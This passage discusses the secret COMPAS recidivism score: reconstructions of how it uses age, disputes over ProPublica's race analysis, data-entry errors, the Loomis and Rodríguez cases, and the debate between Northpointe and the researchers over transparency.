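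Coston writes that the result "casts doubt" on whether COMPAS measures anything beyond youth, but adds that a failed test is inconclusive. Passing the test would not have proved the score valid either, because rearrest is a poor measure of crime. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend, though courts use such scores for them too.

Coston converts the deciles separately for each outcome so that differences in base rates will not distort the comparison, but it still calls for caution because the two outcomes are not equally hard to predict. About 21% of the defendants in ProPublica's file are under 25, and 45% were rearrested. Using those percentages as the predicted probabilities for every defendant would give an average log loss of about 0.52 for age and 0.69 for rearrest, so the rarer outcome has the lower loss even without the score.

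Coston's law school example shows a similar pattern. The test found lower losses for high family income, which applies to about 8% of applicants, than for grades, even though the model ranked applicants by income barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.65 for grades).

For COMPAS, the average loss was 0.14 higher for rearrest than for age. A score with no information would produce a gap of 0.17, so COMPAS seems somewhat more informative about rearrest than about youth. The AUCs support this only weakly, at 0.702 for rearrest and 0.690 for being under 25.

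## Reconstructing the secret formula: age, race and errors

COMPAS scores are closely tied to age, with younger defendants scoring higher, partly because the formula uses age directly. How it uses age matters to the debate about race because Black defendants in Broward County are younger on average than white ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the secret formula from the published scores. They concluded that the company had incorrectly described the role of age and that ProPublica's evidence that the scores depend on race was unsound. They also argued that courts should stop using secret scores.

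### The documented formula

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the raw score for violent recidivism. With a separate symbol for each weight, it is:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The company does not publish the weights. The last three terms are subscales, each combining several items from the questionnaire or the criminal record. The general recidivism score has the same two age terms, but its subscales are criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse. The dispute over the number of inputs may arise partly because each formula has only five terms, but its subscales draw on up to 26 items.

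Only the two ages lower the score. Nobody's age at first arrest can exceed their current age, so the lowest score at any age belongs to someone whose first arrest has just happened and who has the least risky value on every subscale. For such people the two ages are equal and the subscales add nothing, which leaves:

lowest score = −(w₁ + w₂) × age

A plot of the lowest score at each age should therefore be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve instead, steep among young defendants and flatter among older ones. For the general score, they approximated it with three straight pieces:

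| Age | Lowest raw score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

Ten more years lower the minimum score by 0.56 at age 20 but by 0.21 at age 50. The minimum is about −1.30 for a 20-year-old and −2.58 for a 50-year-old, a difference more than twice the width of the "medium" band in Northpointe's composite norm group. The curve for the violent score bends even more, with each extra year lowering the minimum by 0.205 before about age 22 and by 0.026 after about 48.

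### The assumption behind the curve

The argument works only if, at nearly every age, someone in the data has the least risky value on everything else. If no 19-year-old in the data had the least risky answers about school and work, the lowest observed score at 19 would be too high, and a straight line could look like a curve.

Rudin and colleagues could check this only in part, because the public records do not include defendants' answers to the interview questions.

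| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items they could calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

At most ages they found people with no earlier record whose first arrest was the current one. The evidence is indirect for the subscales they could not see. At many ages several people, sometimes six or seven, share the same lowest score, and this minimum changes smoothly with age. If hidden answers were raising these scores, they would have to raise them by the same amount for everyone at the minimum.

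Rudin and colleagues also checked whether the curve appeared only because the data include more young people, and so more extreme scores among them. The curve hardly changed when they limited each age to 150 randomly chosen people. A curve is therefore much more likely than a line, though its exact shape is less certain.

### ProPublica's regression on race

ProPublica had used logistic regression to compare the chances of a medium or high score for defendants of different races. The model controlled for sex, age, number of priors, the severity of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again. Its coefficients imply an 18% chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no new arrest, and a 26% chance for a Black man with the same characteristics.

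Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression without the people who had less than two years of follow-up, the group behind the error Barenstein reported. They got a slightly larger coefficient for Black defendants (0.521, against ProPublica's 0.477), but they dispute what ProPublica concluded from the regression.

ProPublica's regression divides age into three broad bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike, although the curve puts their lowest scores 0.34 apart. If Black defendants are younger than white defendants within a band, the regression attributes part of the effect of age to race. It also leaves out the questionnaire answers about work, school and drugs, which affect the score and may be correlated with race.

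Rudin and colleagues tested whether COMPAS depends on race by subtracting the age curve from each general score and trying to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, with and without race. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. Including race also improved the predictions of three other methods only slightly. Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

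That goes further than the numbers allow. Both models predicted the remainder poorly, with a typical error almost as wide as the medium band. A small drop in error can also hide a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose that half the defendants are Black and that race is unrelated to the other features. A drop from 0.521 to 0.506 would then correspond to an average gap of about 0.25 raw points between Black defendants and others:

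2 × √(0.521² − 0.506²) ≈ 0.25

By a rough calculation, 0.25 points is about one decile in the middle of the scale, or about the same effect as being four or five years younger. Such a gap could come entirely from the vocational and substance-abuse answers, none of which Rudin and colleagues had. They showed that ProPublica had not established that the score depends on race beyond age and criminal record, but they did not rule out such a dependence.

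They also reject ProPublica's comparison of error rates. They argue that by controlling for age and criminal history, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair, so a gap in error rates calculated without them is not evidence of bias. This does not follow, because a person can control for age to find out where a gap comes from and still object to which group bears more of the mistakes. ProPublica defended its use of error rates in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, but that reply to the company predates this criticism.

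### A rule that uses only age

Rudin and colleagues showed how age alone can produce unequal errors by testing a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for no one else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the rule flags more Black defendants, including more who are not arrested again.

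The gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large as those for the age rule, so age alone accounts for only part of the disparity. Rudin and colleagues call the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition in their abstract, but they acknowledge in the article that COMPAS seems more unfair.

The rule's advantage is that everyone can see what it does, so people can argue directly about whether courts should use age. Rudin and colleagues don't settle that question, but they suggest comparing error rates within each age group. They also note that any policy aimed at young people would still disproportionately affect Black defendants.

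### Long records and low scores

Rudin and colleagues also list defendants, under changed names, whose violence scores look too low for their records. One scored 1 despite 22 prior arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Another who scored 1 had been charged with attempted murder and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery.

Surprisingly low scores are harder to explain than surprisingly high ones, which might reflect answers that outsiders cannot see. In the documented formula, only the age terms can offset a long record. Rudin and colleagues write that the low scores "should be impossible" unless someone entered the data incorrectly or left something out. Elsewhere they are more cautious and say they cannot tell whether the scores are errors.

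The caution is justified because an older defendant might have a long record and a low violent score without any mistake, and their list gives no ages. On their own curve, the lowest violent score for a 50-year-old is 1.88 points below that for a 20-year-old, and they found that criminal history added little to the violent score. Some of the listed charges may also belong to the current case, which COMPAS does not count, or to someone else. If the 3.75% matching error rate that ProPublica found in its sample applied throughout, about 440 of the 11,757 pretrial defendants would have the wrong record.

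Rudin and colleagues argue more generally that if 1% of data entries are wrong, almost every questionnaire with more than 100 questions could contain several mistakes. This overstates the problem. If errors are independent, about 75% of questionnaires with 137 entries would contain at least one mistake, and 40% would contain two or more. The 26 items behind a single risk score would have a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake, which is still high for a score that can affect whether someone goes to jail.

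### Rodríguez, Loomis and the right to check a score

In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler recounts in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) that he found a mistake in one of the inputs. Without knowing how much weight COMPAS gave each input, he could not show how much the mistake mattered, and nobody corrected it. The board released him the next year with the same score.

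Rudin and colleagues attribute the refusal to the miscalculated score and do not mention his later release. How much the mistake changed the score is unknown, and a high score evidently did not rule out parole. The case is better evidence for their narrower point that a prisoner needs the formula as well as the inputs to prove that an error made a difference.

New York's board was still using a version called COMPAS Re-entry in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in a *Times Union* op-ed (summarised by Fordham Law News, 2023).

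Eric Loomis challenged COMPAS's secrecy in court. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited that rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. An expert witness later testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

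Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from checking the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider COMPAS within certain limits. The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), which adds that the tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing.

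The court relied partly on Northpointe's practitioner's guide when it rejected the argument about secrecy. Rudin and colleagues later found that the formula in an edition of that guide did not fit the scores. The court did require presentence reports to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. It also noted that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said he would have imposed it without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

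Slobogin objects that the ruling limits a defendant's ability to find out who was in the norm group. He thinks this conflicts with the rule, nominally adopted in Wisconsin, that expert evidence must fit the case.

Rudin and colleagues see transparency as a form of procedural fairness. They argue that people whose liberty depends on an error-prone system should be entitled to an explanation they can check. Judges also need an explanation, because COMPAS does not count the current charge. One defendant charged with kidnapping had no prior crimes and scored 1. A judge who does not know how the score weighs a criminal record has no clear basis for deciding how much to add for the new charge.

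Open models such as the CORELS rule list were about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County. This makes it hard to defend COMPAS's secrecy on the grounds that trade secrets lead to better predictions by giving companies a reason to invest in research.

### Northpointe's reply

The journal published several commentaries with the article. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers their main objections.

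Jackson and Mendoza called the published formula a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that details of how the company transforms variables did not belong there. The company's website also describes equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) as an overview. Jackson and Mendoza did not dispute the curve in this reply. Their comment about transformations suggests that Northpointe transforms age before applying the weight. If so, Rudin and colleagues were right about the general shape, and anyone who took the printed equation literally would be misled.

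Their criticism of the reconstruction was more damaging. To check whether their curve captured the whole effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had predicted the remaining score with and without current age. But both models included age at first arrest, which is related to current age and could stand in for it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The documented formula includes that variable, however, so their method may miss real effects.

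Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they grouped same-day charges into one arrest, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their counting method therefore probably explains part of their original finding that criminal history mattered little. This also weakens their suggestion that COMPAS might rely heavily on questions about income and employment instead.

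On secrecy, Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have that access. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, wrote in his own commentary that a judge in a case like Loomis's understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

Northpointe also accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing secrecy with complexity. The distinction is fair, since a simple formula can be secret and a published one can be too complicated to follow. But the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed features, which makes it harder to explain why courts need a secret version. Rudin and colleagues welcomed Northpointe's statement that it was trying to make the model public under a patent. A patent could protect the company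 from competitors without hiding the formula from defendants.

### What an open formula would not settle

In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that transparency matters but doubted that a simple public formula was enough. She pointed out that a risk score only informs a decision, and no equation sets out how a judge should combine it with everything else. She also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a secret one. ProPublica's work supports this argument, because it found the gap in error rates using only scores and arrest records. Publishing the formula would not reveal which crimes never led to an arrest.

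Rudin and colleagues answered that many models can be equally accurate on the same data, so developers can look for one that is both simple and fair. They also suggested that ProPublica would not have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. That is speculation, and it assumes COMPAS is such a function, which their own analysis could not confirm.

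In an excerpt published in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, Garrett warned that findings about one tool in one county do not necessarily apply to risk assessment elsewhere. Many other tools are neither secret nor complex. But he saw similar problems in facial recognition and DNA analysis, and he and Rudin later criticised both hidden and overly complex systems in criminal cases in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University thought COMPAS received too much attention given the alternatives. Rudin and colleagues replied that this may be obvious to criminologists but not to the many computer scientists who study fairness using ProPublica's data.

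Shawn Bushway of the RAND Corporation worried that scores based on criminal history give people no credit for changing, for example by taking part in a re-entry programme. Rudin and colleagues replied that they want judges to start from an open score and adjust it for facts missing from the database, rather than rely on age and criminal record alone. They want judges to use a score because a judge deciding without any data is also a "black box".

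Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania made the same point as equivant about the questionnaire's role in assessing needs. Rudin and colleagues accepted this but questioned whether planning someone's treatment requires asking which relatives have committed crimes. They suggested that one or two well-chosen questions might be enough for a particular programme, but nobody has tested this yet.

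Rudin and colleagues ended their rejoinder by criticising the paired cases in *Machine Bias*. In one pair, ProPublica reported that a white defendant scored 1 despite three drunk-driving offences and a battery, while a Black defendant scored 6 with only two misdemeanours. When Rudin and colleagues searched the county's records, they found only two drunk-driving cases for the white defendant, both from the same day. They warned that hand-picked examples from error-prone records can make a false hypothesis look convincing. That warning also applies to their own list of people with long records and low scores.
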